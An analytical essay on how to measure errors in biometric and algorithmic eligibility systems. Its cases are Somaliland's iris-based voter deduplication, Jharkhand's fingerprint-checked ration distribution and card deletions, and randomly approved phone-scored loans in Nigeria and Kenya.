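In June 2014, Somaliland's electoral commission ran a trial registration in Hargeisa, the capital, and Baki, a small town about 60 miles away. Operators collected data for five days, and the commission deliberately included duplicate registrations. It then sent 1,062 records to Kevin Bowyer, a biometrics researcher at the University of Notre Dame in the United States, and his doctoral students Estefan Ortiz and Amanda Sgroi. Each record had one image of each iris, 2,124 images in all. The researchers did not know how many duplicates the commission had included.

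Their software identified 450 duplicates, each a pair of registration numbers that appeared to belong to one person. The result was ambiguous for a few pairs, so the researchers inspected the images by eye, identified seven more duplicates, and reported all 457 to the commission. Roy Dalle Vedove, an elections specialist who worked with the commission, replied that its own analysis confirmed their results. VOA's *To Improve Trust in Its Elections, Somaliland Goes High-tech* (2017) reports that the researchers had found all 457 duplicates and had not wrongly matched anyone.

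Without the visual inspection, the software would have missed seven of the 457, or 1.5%. Inspection helped because the researchers looked at pairs that scored below the software's threshold for a duplicate. An examiner who sees only the pairs above the threshold can remove false matches but cannot find missed duplicates. The researchers were also iris specialists with a few pairs to examine, whereas staff on a national register might have thousands.

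The trial was a better test of missed duplicates than of false matches. It found all 457 duplicates, so by the rule of three the true miss rate is at most about 0.7% for duplicates like these. The real limit is somewhat higher if some people registered three or more times, because their pairs are not independent. The trial found no false matches among about 563,000 pairs, but the true rate could still be as high as one in 190,000. At that rate, the full register of 873,331 people would have produced about 2 million false pairs.

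### The register that followed

Somaliland registered voters with iris scans between January and September 2016, using 350 portable kits, many of them in remote areas. Horn Diplomat's *Conclusion of the Voter Registration Process and Election Preparations* (2017) reports that 873,331 people registered and 704,089 were on the final list. *Somaliland Elections on Track for November* (Hassan, 2017) reports the commission's spokesman as saying that 169,242 people had not collected their voter cards because drought had forced people to move. By his account, the difference between the two totals is not a count of deleted duplicates.

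The only figure for duplicates is a company's estimate, repeated in Biometric Update's *Somaliland election saw Iris ID technology deployed*, that the system found 30,000. If the total of 873,331 excludes them, about 3% of registrations were duplicates, compared with a suspected 30% in the earlier register. The estimate also suggests that the software produced far fewer than 2 million false pairs.

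The fall from 30% to 3% could mean that the scans discouraged people from trying to register twice, or that the software missed many who did. The 2014 trial makes the first explanation more likely. Domestic observers reported no complaints about the technology, but this is weak evidence, since someone who manages to register twice will not complain. The commission could have tested the system by sending volunteers to register twice during the national registration.

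### What planted duplicates can prove

The number of planted duplicates limits how precisely an agency can estimate the miss rate. If examiners find all 50 planted duplicates, the true miss rate could still be about 6%. If they also find 30,000 real duplicates, a 6% miss rate would leave about 1,900 more on the register, while the 0.7% limit from the Somaliland trial would leave about 200.

These calculations assume that planted duplicates are as hard to find as real ones, but the planted ones may well be easier. A volunteer looks straight into the camera, while a cheat might squint or move. Bowyer warned of a similar weakness in fingerprinting, where people could exploit unreliable scans to register more than once. Some direct evidence comes from India, where UIDAI tested its system with 21,000 duplicates that staff had verified from personal details. Nadhamuni noted that the images in this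 test set seemed better than those of the population as a whole.

In the following invented example, the software misses 0.5% of duplicates with good images and 20% of those with poor ones.

| | Share with poor images | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Planted duplicates | 5% | 1.5% |
| Real duplicates | 40% | 8.3% |

The test would show a miss rate of 1.5% even if the software missed 8.3% of real duplicates. The agency would do better to plant enough duplicates with poor images to measure their miss rate separately. It would then find that the software misses 20% of them, but it would still have to guess how many cheats submit poor images.

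Real registers also contain kinds of duplicates that a tester may not think of. Nadhamuni reports that 40% of suspected duplicates in India arose because operators used their own biometrics to help residents. The same fingerprints could then appear under several names, each belonging to a real person with a right to enrol. An examiner who compared only the fingerprints would correctly find a match, but might then wrongly refuse the resident.

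A good test therefore includes these cases too, and covers the whole process from the registration desk to the examiner's decision. Each volunteer should register more than once, on different days, with different operators and under different names. Someone outside the examining team should keep a list of the planted records and delete those records afterwards. The tester should also plant pairs of different people who look alike, because an examiner who calls every pair a duplicate would find all the planted duplicates.

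### How well staff recognise faces

Many registers include a photograph, and an examiner who cannot interpret a fingerprint may rely on the face. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) measured how well people compare faces with the system Australia's passport office uses to look for applicants who already hold a passport under another name.

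The software searched more than a million passport photographs and returned the eight faces most similar to each applicant's. In half of the lists, the researchers replaced the least similar face with an older photograph of the applicant. Participants had to pick out the applicant or say that none of the eight matched. In the first experiment, 36 students were right on 45% of the lists for adults and 39% of those for children.

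The second experiment compared untrained people with passport staff, who had 18 seconds for each list.

| Group | Number of people | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained participants | 48 | 47.6% |
| Review staff, who check lists as one of many tasks | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

Someone who answered "no match" every time would have scored 50%, slightly more than the review staff, without catching any duplicates. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of an adjudicator, and an agency needs separate rates for missed duplicates and false matches.

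Years in the job made no measurable difference to accuracy. Review staff had worked at the passport office for between two months and 26 years, and individual officers' accuracy ranged from 20% to 85%. The specialists picked the wrong face less often than the others, but they were just as likely to say that nobody matched when the applicant was in the list. With only seven specialists and no formal selection process, the experiment could not show whether they had learned the skill or had always been good at it.

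Staff also make mistakes when they compare a photograph with a live person. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, had 30 passport officers check students against photographs taken only days before. The officers accepted 14% of the photographs that showed someone else and rejected 6% of the genuine ones. Nearly all had taken a short course that taught them to compare faces feature by feature. The researchers recommended choosing staff by testing how well they match faces, since neither experience nor this training predicted it.

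These rates would not apply directly to a new voter register. The adults' passport photographs were taken almost ten years apart on average, while a person who registers twice in one campaign may do so within weeks. Examining irises or fingerprints is also a different task from comparing faces. But the experiments are a good reason not to assume that a human check is accurate just because an experienced official does it.

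### Combining human and machine judgements

An adjudicator usually knows that the software has flagged a pair as a possible match. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested the effect of such information on 376 volunteers, but excluded 33 of them for failing a screening question with celebrity faces. The volunteers judged 12 difficult pairs of faces. Some saw the pairs labelled "same person" or "different people", supposedly by a computer or another human, and a control group saw no labels.

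The labels changed how much similarity people required before calling two faces a match, but not how well they could tell faces apart. Volunteers wrongly matched 25% of the pairs of different people when the pairs were labelled "same", and 17% when they were labelled "different". Whether volunteers thought the label came from a computer or a human made no difference.

Suppose software flags 500 real duplicates and 500 false ones, and adjudicators perform like these volunteers.

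| Label the adjudicator sees | Real duplicates confirmed | Real duplicates cleared by mistake | False matches confirmed by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 350 | 150 | 95 |
| "Same person" | 360 | 140 | 125 |
| "Different people" | 330 | 170 | 85 |

In each row, the adjudicators clear most of the people the software wrongly flagged, but they also let through at least 140 duplicates it had found. The whole system's miss rate can therefore be far higher than the rate a vendor measures for its software.

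Howard and colleagues suggest that examiners could judge a pair without seeing the software's result, and that a third party could combine the two judgements. They cite earlier research in which such combinations improved accuracy. An agency could apply this to deduplication by mixing flagged pairs with pairs the software classified as different, so that adjudicators cannot assume every pair is suspicious. This approach takes extra work, and it helps only if people and software tend to make different mistakes. Howard and colleagues note that both may confuse the same similar-looking faces.

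Adjudicators may also perform worse in daily work than in experiments, because real matches are rare. White and colleagues cite an estimate that one in 400 passport applications is fraudulent, and research in which people missed more mismatched identities when these were uncommon. They suggest inserting known matches into the lists that staff check. Passport staff check about 60 lists a day, so planting a match in one of every 50 would give each officer about 260 test cases in a working year, enough to measure the officer's miss rate to within about six percentage points. Planting many more could distort the result, because staff would expect matches and look harder.

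When the images do not settle a case, the agency can ask both registrants to come to the office at the same time. If two people arrive, the agency knows the records are not duplicates without needing an older document. If only one person comes, the other record may be false, or its owner may be ill or far away. In Somaliland, 169,242 people did not collect their voter cards during the drought, so deleting the records of everyone who did not appear would have removed many real voters.

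## Finding people turned away by fingerprint checks

Somaliland scanned each voter's irises once, but in much of India, families who buy subsidised grain have to prove their identity with a fingerprint every month. Each check can turn away someone who qualifies. The device that reads the fingerprint also logs each sale, and officials may use that log to judge how well the system works, but it has no entry for a family that never reaches the scanner.

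### One month's rations in Jharkhand

Jharkhand, a state in eastern India, began putting electronic sales devices in its ration shops in August 2016. A household with a ration card can buy 5 kg of grain per member each month at 80% to 90% below the market price. Before the devices arrived, anyone listed on the card could collect the grain by showing it. Neighbours sometimes collected it instead, and officials rarely audited the dealer's ledger.

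*Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2020) describes the new procedure. The dealer types in the card number, and the device lists the family members who have an Aadhaar number linked to the card. The dealer selects the person who has come, and that person puts a finger on the scanner. The device checks the print against the central Aadhaar database over the mobile network. After three failures, the person can ask for a one-time password by text message. Once the check succeeds, the device shows how much the household can buy, and the dealer enters the amount handed over. The device then prints a receipt and reads out the details in Hindi, though customers often reported getting no receipt or hearing nothing.

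The devices worked this way in 81% of shops. In another 15% they worked offline, storing fingerprints for later upload without checking them, and in the remaining 4% they went online whenever they had a signal. The table lists what can go wrong in a shop whose device works online.

| What goes wrong | What the family gets | What the electronic records contain |
|---|---|---|
| No family member has a linked number, so the device lists nobody | Nothing | No attempt |
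| The only linked member is ill or working elsewhere | Nothing | No attempt |
| The network is down | Nothing that day | No request to the database |
| The scanner cannot match a worn fingerprint, and the family has no phone for the password | Nothing | Failed attempts, if the database keeps them |
| The family stops coming after several wasted trips | Nothing | No attempt |
| The dealer hands over less than the amount entered | Part of the ration | A successful sale of the full amount |

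Of these problems, only the worn fingerprint could be recorded as a failed check. Most of the others leave no record, and the dealer's theft is recorded as a successful check.

### A 98% success rate with 10% of households excluded

In an invented example, 1,000 eligible households hold ration cards. Each visit at which someone tries the scanner counts as one attempt, however many times they press a finger on it.

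| Households | Number | Attempts | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeed on the first visit | 897 | 897 | 897 |
| Fail once, then succeed | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Fail once and give up | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Have no linked number | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Stopped coming in earlier months | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 918 | 900 |

Of 918 attempts, 900 succeed, a success rate of 98%. But 100 of the 1,000 households get nothing, so the exclusion error rate is 10%. The log could reveal at most 15 of these 100 households.

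If the 15 households that gave up don't return next month and nothing else changes, there will be 903 attempts and 900 successes. The success rate will rise to 99.7%, although the same 100 households will still get no grain. An official who watches only this rate would think the system had improved.

The result also depends on how many tries are counted. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2022), in *Integrating Biometric Authentication in India's Welfare Programs*, cite a survey of 633 households in Rajasthan. Fewer than a quarter of beneficiaries could authenticate on the first try, but about 96% could within four tries. An agency could use either figure to describe the same system. Of the people refused rations because authentication failed, 70% had to come back the next day.

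### The randomised rollout

To measure how the devices affected families, the researchers worked with the Jharkhand government to randomise the order in which areas received them. Of 132 sub-districts, 87 got devices early and 45 got them later. Interviewers tried to survey 3,960 households drawn from the state's list of cardholders, and reached 97% of them at least once. Because the sample came from that list rather than the sales log, it included people who never went to a shop.

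The researchers compared what these households received with what the state had sent to the shops. The difference is leakage, mostly grain that dealers keep or sell elsewhere. The table gives monthly averages per card for January to March 2017, though the comparisons for collection costs and wasted trips may cover a shorter period.

| | Areas without devices | Estimated effect of devices |
|---|---|---|
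| Value of goods the state sent | Rs 579 | +Rs 12 |
| Value of goods the household received | Rs 463 | −Rs 1 |
| Leakage | Rs 116 | +Rs 14 |
| Share of households receiving nothing | 15% | +2.4 points |
| Household's cost of collecting rations | Rs 41 | +Rs 7 |
| Wasted trips to the shop | 0.13 | +0.13 |

The devices did not reduce leakage. The estimated increase of Rs 14 could easily be due to chance, but the data rule out a fall of more than 1.7% of the value sent. One reason is that fake households, whose rations a fingerprint check could stop, held at most 3% of the cards. A matching fingerprint also does not prove the dealer handed over the full ration, and the state was still sending shops enough grain for every card.

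The 2.4-point increase in households receiving nothing would amount to nearly 300,000 people if it applied across the areas that had devices. The increase is just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (95% range about −0.3 to 5.1 points). The evidence of harm is much stronger for the 23% of households that had no linked number when the study began. Their chance of receiving nothing rose by 10 points, from about 15%, and they lost Rs 49 a month, an eighth of what similar households received elsewhere. These households also tended to be poorer and less educated than the others.

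Muralidharan and colleagues may go too far in concluding that unlinked cards account for the overall loss of access. Among households with a linked number, the estimated share receiving nothing rose by 2.3 points, which could be chance or a real effect. Linked households were more than three times as numerous as unlinked ones, so a real increase of that size would affect almost as many families as the 10-point increase among the unlinked. The experiment therefore gives good evidence of harm to unlinked households but does not rule out harm from the fingerprint scanner itself.

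In the comparison areas, which still used paper cards, 15% of households got nothing. Without that figure, someone might have blamed the devices for every household that got nothing. In a large 2019 survey that Muralidharan and colleagues cite, 1.5% of people reported losing access to rations because of Aadhaar and 3.2% for other reasons. A household survey can find people who aren't getting rations, but estimating how many of them the fingerprint check excluded requires a comparison group.

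### When the log began to determine supplies

In July 2017, Jharkhand started using the sales records to decide how much rice and wheat to send each shop, a process called reconciliation. It sent a full month's supply minus the grain the dealer should still have had in stock. This could stop dealers from claiming rations for people who never came, but it also made families depend on whether the records were accurate and whether the dealer still had the grain.

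Suppose a dealer has distributed 85% of each month's supply for eight months. The log shows eight leftovers of 15%, or 120% of a month's supply, so the state sends nothing in the first month of reconciliation. If the leftover grain is still in the storeroom, the dealer can distribute 85% as usual and have 35% left. The state would then send 65% in the second month and 85% from the third month on. But if the dealer has already sold the leftovers, customers get nothing in the first month.

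Areas that had used the devices for longer had larger stocks on record, and families there lost more.

| First month of reconciliation | Areas with early devices | Areas with late devices |
|---|---|---|
| Months of device records | 11 | 2 |
| Average recorded stock per shop | 7,715 kg | 3,346 kg |
| Fall in value the state sent per card | Rs 182 | Rs 92 |
| Fall in value the household received | Rs 62 | Rs 20 |
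| Rise in households receiving nothing | 13 points | 4.3 points |

Reconciliation began everywhere at once, so this part of the study was not randomised. The researchers compared the months before and after it started. As a check, they also looked at sugar, salt and kerosene, which the state did not reconcile. They estimate that an additional 1.2 to 1.7 million people received nothing in July 2017, depending on when districts outside the study got their devices.

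Adding the roughly 300,000 people affected by authentication brings the total who lost access at some point to 1.5 to 2 million. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025) report the same range in the version published in *The Review of Economics and Statistics*. Most lost their rations because of how the state used the log, and the fingerprint check alone accounts for perhaps a fifth of the total.

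The log became less reliable too. Families now had a reason to confirm more grain than they received, because a smaller recorded sale meant a smaller delivery to their shop the next month. In surveys, households systematically reported receiving less than the amounts in their sales records. From the second month, many shops also had negative stocks on record, which is physically impossible. Dealers pressed for exemptions and often got them, and the state suspended reconciliation after four months.

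### Ration cards deleted as fake

Jharkhand also deleted 144,161 ration cards in the ten study districts between October 2016 and May 2018. This was 6% of the total, three times the proportion it had deleted in the previous two years. The state deleted 36% of cards with no linked number, compared with 2% of cards with one. According to the researchers Drèze, Khera and Somanchi, it listed the cancellation of "fake ration cards" among its major achievements in September 2017.

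The household survey provided a way to check that description. The Wire reports that 213 of the 3,901 sampled cards had been deleted and that only 26 of those were fake, so 187, or 88%, belonged to real households. If the 213 cards were a simple random sample, the margin of error for that percentage would be about 4 points. It is probably somewhat wider because the researchers sampled ten households per shop.

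The survey counted a card as fake only if interviewers failed to find the household after at least two attempts and two neighbours confirmed that it did not exist. All other households counted as real, whether or not they still qualified for subsidised grain. The Wire's statement that 88% qualified therefore goes beyond what the survey measured. Drèze and colleagues think that few of these households were ineligible, since most rural households in Jharkhand qualify and the deletions had little to do with eligibility. That is plausible, but nobody checked each family's eligibility. The 88% also cannot be compared with the 7.5% from Telangana, where officials were deciding whether families qualified.

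If the survey result holds for all 144,161 deleted cards, about 127,000 of them belonged to real households. Drèze and colleagues say the state did not tell cardholders that it had cancelled their cards, or why. One deleted card belonged to the family of Santoshi Kumari, an 11-year-old girl who died in September 2017 after going hungry. The state government blamed malaria, but its food minister confirmed that the state had cancelled the family's card because it was not linked to Aadhaar.

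Deleting cards also makes the statistics look better. In the earlier example, 900 of 1,000 cardholding households got grain. If the state deletes the 60 unlinked cards, it can report that 900 of 940 households, or 96%, got grain. The share of cards with a linked number would also rise to 100%. In the areas with early devices, this share rose from 94.5% in October 2016 to 99.8% in May 2018. Many families linked their numbers, but deletions may account for part of the increase.

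### The dispute over leakage

Drèze and colleagues accept the experiment's findings that fingerprint checks alone did not reduce leakage, made it harder to collect rations and excluded some families. They and a co-author had surveyed 890 Jharkhand households in June 2017 and called the outcome "pain without gain". Both groups of researchers also agree that reconciliation took grain away from many more families, but they disagree about whether it reduced corruption as well.

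The argument began when Muralidharan and his co-authors wrote in newspaper and online summaries that leakage had gone down. Drèze and colleagues objected that readers would think the randomised experiment had shown this, although it had found no reduction in leakage from authentication. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar replied that they had not meant to mislead anyone, but accepted that they should have made the distinction clear.

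They still defend the finding, arguing that leakage fell abruptly in July 2017 and only for rice and wheat. The fall was larger in areas randomly chosen to receive devices earlier, as expected if reconciliation caused it. Earlier in 2017, before reconciliation began, dealers in those areas had also expected the bribe for a shop licence to be 72% lower. This evidence is weaker than the rest because only about a third of the dealers answered the question about bribes.

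Drèze and colleagues see the fall as "a temporary recovery of past leakages". The study measures leakage as the value the state sent in a month minus the value families received that month. By this measure, leakage falls when dealers hand out grain they had held back earlier, even if they go on cheating at the same rate once the old stock is gone.

The study's numbers support this reading for the first month. Leakage of rice and wheat averaged Rs 86 per card in January 2017, and in July it fell by Rs 121 in the areas with early devices. Unless leakage had grown by about 40% in between, families in those areas received more grain than the state sent, so some of it must have come from old stock. The sudden drop and the comparison goods are good evidence that reconciliation caused the change, but they cannot show that it would have lasted.

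Muralidharan and his co-authors also estimate what would have happened if the state had ignored dealers' old stocks. They use the random timing of the devices to estimate how much the recorded stock mattered, then calculate the effect for a shop with none. By this estimate, leakage would have fallen by 77% and families would have lost nothing on average. Drèze and colleagues call this very speculative and doubt the method.

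The random timing makes the method stronger than they acknowledge. But it still assumes that having a device for longer affected families only through the recorded stock. That assumption would fail if, for example, dealers who had the device longer had more time to learn how to cheat with it. The estimate is a good reason to try a clean slate, but nobody had observed one by the time the survey ended in November 2017.

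In their final comment in *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, Drèze, Khera and Somanchi (2020) say that they mainly wanted convincing evidence, not necessarily from a randomised experiment, that leakage had fallen and stayed down. The study does not provide it. Jharkhand reintroduced reconciliation in August 2018 and later moved to settling stocks every one or two months, so a new household survey could have tested whether the smaller adjustments worked better.

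### Looking for families with no sales

To find excluded families, a reviewer has to start from the list of cardholders, including cards the state has since deleted, and identify those with no recorded sale. In the invented example, that would be 100 of the 1,000 households. Some of these families may have moved away or not want the grain, so the reviewer has to visit a random sample and ask. In Jharkhand, only 1% of the households that never collected rations said they did not need them. The others had tried and failed, or had not expected to succeed.

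The reviewer should also visit some families with recorded sales and ask how much grain they took home, because a dealer can record more than the family receives. Neither group includes eligible families that never had a card, so finding them requires a survey of all households in an area.

Muralidharan and his co-authors recommend that call centres regularly phone random samples of beneficiaries. This would be faster and cheaper than visits and could have alerted Jharkhand to the empty shops within weeks. But few ration cardholders have a phone number that is always available and correctly linked to their Aadhaar record, which is also why the text-message password often failed as a backup. Calls would tend to miss the same people the password failed, so an agency would still need to visit those it could not reach.

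Agencies can also let families collect benefits when the fingerprint check fails. Andhra Pradesh gradually introduced biometric smartcards for wages and pensions, and staff could make payments manually. Two years into the rollout, fewer than half of payments used biometric authentication. Even so, an earlier randomised study by the same three economists found that leakage in the public employment programme fell from 30.8% to about 18%, and found no evidence that people were excluded. The smartcard programme also brought payments closer to people's homes and took them out of the hands of the officials who reported the work, so the result does not isolate the effect of manual payments, but it shows that a government can reduce leakage without refusing everyone who fails a scan.

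In Andhra Pradesh's Krishna district, village revenue officers can approve ration sales when the technology fails. In a survey there, 2% of beneficiaries said a shop had refused them rations because of a technical failure, and the researchers found that officials resolved these cases quickly. Krishna is the state's richest district, so poorer areas might not do as well.

If the officer has to record each manual approval and the reason for it, the family gets its grain and the reviewer can count the case. A dealer could invent fingerprint failures to obtain extra grain, but a reviewer can check by visiting a sample of the recorded families. A family that the device simply turned away would be much harder to find.

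A family with no recorded sales could also have its card disabled. The central government planned to disable 15.8 million "inactive" cards from October 2026. If officials count a card as inactive because nobody has collected grain on it, these may include the cards of people whose fingerprints failed or who gave up after wasted trips. Anyone who has to reactivate a card by fingerprint could fail the same check again.

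## Learning from loans approved at random

A visitor can ask a family whether it got its grain, but can't find out whether a refused applicant would have repaid a loan. Learning that requires lending to people the software would turn down. Lenders in Nigeria and Kenya have done this with applicants they chose at random.

### From phone data to a credit score

When applicants have no credit history or payslip, lenders often ask for access to their phones. As Chen, Even-Tov and colleagues explain in *Digital Lending and Financial Well-Being* (2024), a phone contains data on its owner's contacts, travel and payments. In Kenya, text messages from the mobile-money service M-PESA include the user's balance, so an app that reads them can work out how much money the user usually has.

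The lender turns each past borrower's phone data into numbers, notes who repaid, and uses a statistical model to find the weights that best predict default. It then applies those weights to new applicants. Training Togo's phone-based poverty scores required a household survey, whereas a lender records repayments anyway.

The weights in this example are invented. They add up to the logarithm of the odds of default, where the odds are the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment.

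| Item | Applicant | Adds to log odds |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | 0.2 |
| Usual M-PESA balance above KSh 500 | yes | −0.8 |
| Buys airtime every week | yes | −0.4 |
| Most contacts who borrowed repaid on time | yes | −0.6 |
| Total | | −1.6 |

The odds of default are *e* to the power −1.6, or about 0.20, which is a 17% chance. If the lender refuses anyone above 20%, this applicant gets her loan. Another applicant has the same balance and airtime, but his contacts repaid late. His total is −1.0, which gives a 27% chance of default, so the lender refuses him. The Kenyan lender that Chen and colleagues studied has data on whether an applicant's contacts repaid, though it may not use that data in its score.

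Some lenders use machine learning to produce the whole credit score, while others use it only for tasks such as detecting fraud, according to *Cracking the Credit Code* by IFC, the World Bank Group's private-sector arm.

### Why the lender never sees a wrong refusal

Suppose a lender scores 10,000 loan applicants and uses the scores to accept 6,000 and refuse 4,000. Of those accepted, 5,400 repay, so the default rate is 10%. The lender's records would be the same whether all 4,000 refused applicants would have defaulted or 3,600 of them would have repaid. In the second case, the refused applicants would have repaid at the same 90% rate as the accepted ones, so the score would be worthless for predicting repayment.

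These are the selective labels described at the start, and they also affect the next version of the score. If the first version wrongly refuses market traders because their balances are low at night, the lender never learns whether they would have repaid, so it has no data to correct the weights. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) warn in *Fighting Sampling Bias* that testing a score only on accepted borrowers also makes it look more accurate than it is, because those borrowers are the applicants it rated safest.

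### Guessing the missing repayments

Lenders often try to estimate whether refused applicants would have repaid, a practice they call reject inference. One method fits a model to accepted borrowers and uses it to label each refused applicant as likely to repay or likely to default. Another gives extra weight to the accepted borrowers who most resemble the refused ones. A third assumes that refused applicants are riskier than accepted ones with similar scores, by an amount the lender chooses.

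The first two methods normally rely on the assumption that data are "missing at random". Let *X* be the lender's data on an applicant, *y* whether the applicant would default, and *a* whether the lender accepts. The assumption is

P(*a* | *X*, *y*) = P(*a* | *X*)

In words, among applicants with the same data, the lender's decision is unrelated to whether they would repay. Accepted borrowers can then stand in for refused applicants with the same data.

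Suppose 200 applicants have identical data and a loan officer accepts 100 of them, of whom 80 repay. If the officer chose arbitrarily, about 80 of the other 100 would have repaid too. If the officer had heard which applicants owed money to neighbours and used that to choose, perhaps only 40 would have. In both cases the lender's records show 80 repayments, 20 defaults and 100 blanks, so the two cases cannot be distinguished from the records. Adding more applicants of the same kind would not help, because the outcomes for those refused would still be missing.

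An officer with information the computer lacks can improve decisions, as the home visits showed, but using that information also makes the lender's records harder to learn from. Kozodoi and colleagues mention staff who reject people with court judgments against them despite a good score. If the officer records the reason for each such decision, analysts can include it in *X*.

A lender that always follows its score avoids this problem, but it refuses everyone below the threshold, so it has no repayment records for people with those scores. Analysts have to use the pattern at higher scores to estimate how many would have repaid. If repayment falls from 95% in the best group to 90% in the next and 85% in the one just above the threshold, the rate in the group just below might be 80%, but it could also be 50%.

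Kozodoi and colleagues tested these methods on real loan data that, unusually, included a sample the lender had approved at random. They found that reject inference had only modest potential to improve a score. A more realistic estimate of how a score would perform on all applicants was more useful, and raised profit by about 8% when they used it to decide how many people to accept. The estimate still needs prior beliefs about how refused applicants would have behaved, which lenders can check only by actually lending to such applicants.

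### Approving 200 of 4,000 refusals

The lender in the example can choose 200 of the 4,000 refused applicants at random and lend to them on normal terms. If 140 repay, the lender can fill in the missing row by estimating that about 70% of all the applicants it refused would have repaid. The margin of error, by the formula used for the cancelled ration cards, is 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3/200), or roughly six percentage points.

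| | Would repay | Would default | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 5,400 | 600 | 6,000 |
| Refused | about 2,800 | about 1,200 | 4,000 |
| Total | about 8,200 | about 1,800 | 10,000 |

If "qualifies" means "would repay", the exclusion error rate is 2,800 out of 8,200, or 34%. The lender could not have inferred this from its 10% default rate.

A commercial lender might still reasonably refuse the whole group. If it charges 15% for a one-month loan and loses everything when a borrower defaults, it recovers its money only if at least 87% (1/1.15) of borrowers repay. If only 70% repaid, it would lose about a fifth of what it lent. A public fund might accept that loss to reach the 2,800.

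The lender can learn more by drawing 100 people from the higher-scoring half of the refused group and 100 from the lower-scoring half. Suppose 90 repay in the first sample and 50 in the second. The first result is above the 87% the lender needs, so it could consider lowering its threshold. But that result has a margin of error of about six points, so the lender should first draw a larger sample from the higher-scoring half.

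Some of the people the lender approves will not take the loan, so the estimate covers only people willing to borrow. If 170 of the 200 take it, the margin of error rises to about seven points. Loans of KSh 500 would limit the lost principal from 60 defaults to KSh 30,000, but someone who repays KSh 500 might not repay KSh 10,000. The lender also has to repeat the exercise, because phone behaviour changes over time.

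### The Nigerian trial

*Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial with a private Nigerian lender that scores applicants from their smartphone data. Its loans are typically due after 28 days and cost 15% to 22% a month. Between August 2019 and February 2020, 46,937 new applicants entered the trial. The lender approved half of them regardless of their score, unless the application raised a fraud warning. It approved the rest only if their score was above the threshold.

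The researchers wanted to know how the loans affected people's lives, but the same design can reveal wrong refusals. If the score refused even a modest share of applicants, the automatically approved half included thousands of people whom the lender would normally have turned away, and the lender knows which of them repaid.

Among the 1,618 people in the survey analysis, 7% of loans ended in default and 23% of borrowers defaulted at least once. Both figures include people who scored above and below the threshold, so neither is the repayment rate for automatically approved applicants who scored below it. To calculate that rate, the lender would have to count how many of those applicants repaid their first loan, which would not require a survey.

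The default rate was 7% per loan but 23% per borrower. The lender bars defaulters from borrowing again, so each can default only once. Every 100 borrowers must therefore have taken about 330 loans between them for their 23 defaults to be 7% of loans. Reliable customers borrow and repay repeatedly, which makes the rate per loan much lower than the rate per borrower. The rate per borrower is the relevant one for testing refusals.

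For applicants below the threshold, automatic approval increased borrowing from the lender by about $30. It also raised subjective well-being by 0.28 standard deviations, mostly because people reported fewer symptoms of depression. It had no significant effect on income, spending or the ability to cope with shocks, and the researchers ruled out large effects in either direction. They interviewed people after about three months, when borrowers had yet to repay 46% of the credit they had received, so some of the harm from defaults may have come later.

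### A Kenyan lender and its borrowers' phones

Since April 2018, a private lender with more than 3 million borrowers in Kenya has randomly approved some applicants whom its score would have rejected. It wanted to test the score and find out whether it could safely lend to more people. Chen and colleagues used the experiment to study borrowers' welfare, comparing 5,023 people who received such loans with 4,352 similar applicants whom the lender had rejected.

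They measured welfare mainly through phone data. Compared with the rejected applicants, borrowers' average transaction rose by 14.9%, they visited 9.4% more cities and their phones had 26.8% more text messages. Their self-reported income also rose by 20.8%. These results are more favourable than the Nigerian ones, but the evidence is weaker than one would expect from random approval.

The main problem is that the lender collected these data when someone applied for a loan, so the comparison includes only people who applied again. Random approval makes the two groups alike at the start, but the people who return may still differ. If 100 people got loans and 30 of them defaulted and never came back, the study would leave out the borrowers whom the loan harmed most, which is another case of the selective labels problem.

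Chen and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They matched borrowers with rejected applicants who had similar scores and had applied at similar times. They also checked two kinds of measure, transactions and travel, against data that the app collects automatically, and found similar results. But the app collects nothing from people who have deleted it, and a borrower who cannot repay has a reason to delete it.

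The phone measures also may not capture welfare. A loan can generate text messages, such as payment confirmations and reminders, without making anyone better off. People may travel to more cities because business is good or because they are looking for work. The income figures come from loan applications, where people want to look creditworthy. Rejected applicants have the same motive, but someone who has already borrowed may know better what the lender wants to hear. These problems do not affect the lender's test of its refusals, which depends on whether people repaid.

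### Kenya's Hustler Fund

Kenya's government launched its own phone lender, the Financial Inclusion Fund or "Hustler Fund", on 30 November 2022. The Kenya Human Rights Commission's *Failing the Hustlers* (2025) puts the fund's start-up capital at KSh 50 billion, but the treasury had provided only KSh 12.8 billion by June 2024. The fund lends without collateral at 8% a year and puts 5% of each loan into the borrower's savings, according to Mwanaspoti's *KCB taps Hustler Fund data to offer Sh1.5bn daily mobile-based loans*. KCB, a commercial bank, developed the credit score and runs the lending platform, according to TechTrendsKE's *KCB's Mobile Lending Surge Traces Back to a Simple Source* (2026).

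The score is based on how people handle the loans themselves. The Standard's *What credit score means to hustlers* explains that borrowers start with a small sum, such as KSh 500, and can borrow more once they repay. The fund blocks those who don't repay. Amadala (2025), in *Hustler Fund has built credit footprints for 27 million people*, reports a government claim that 26.9 million Kenyans now have a credit profile. The score has nine bands, from excellent to poor, and loan limits go up to KSh 150,000.

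This design avoids much of the selective labels problem, because the fund can observe how people with no credit history handle a first small loan. The problem returns for people it has blocked, who cannot show that they would repay another loan. By June 2025, the fund had not set a loan limit for 4.3 million registered customers, yet it lent to 38,893 of them. Their repayments would be a poor guide to how the rest would repay, because these borrowers were not chosen at random.

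### What the auditors could not confirm

Learning from small loans also requires knowing who repaid. Kenya's Auditor-General issued a disclaimer of opinion on the fund's first accounts and again on those for the year to June 2024. A disclaimer means the records are too poor for the auditor to form an opinion, not that the accounts are false. The auditor gave a qualified opinion for the following year, meaning the accounts were fair except for specified problems.

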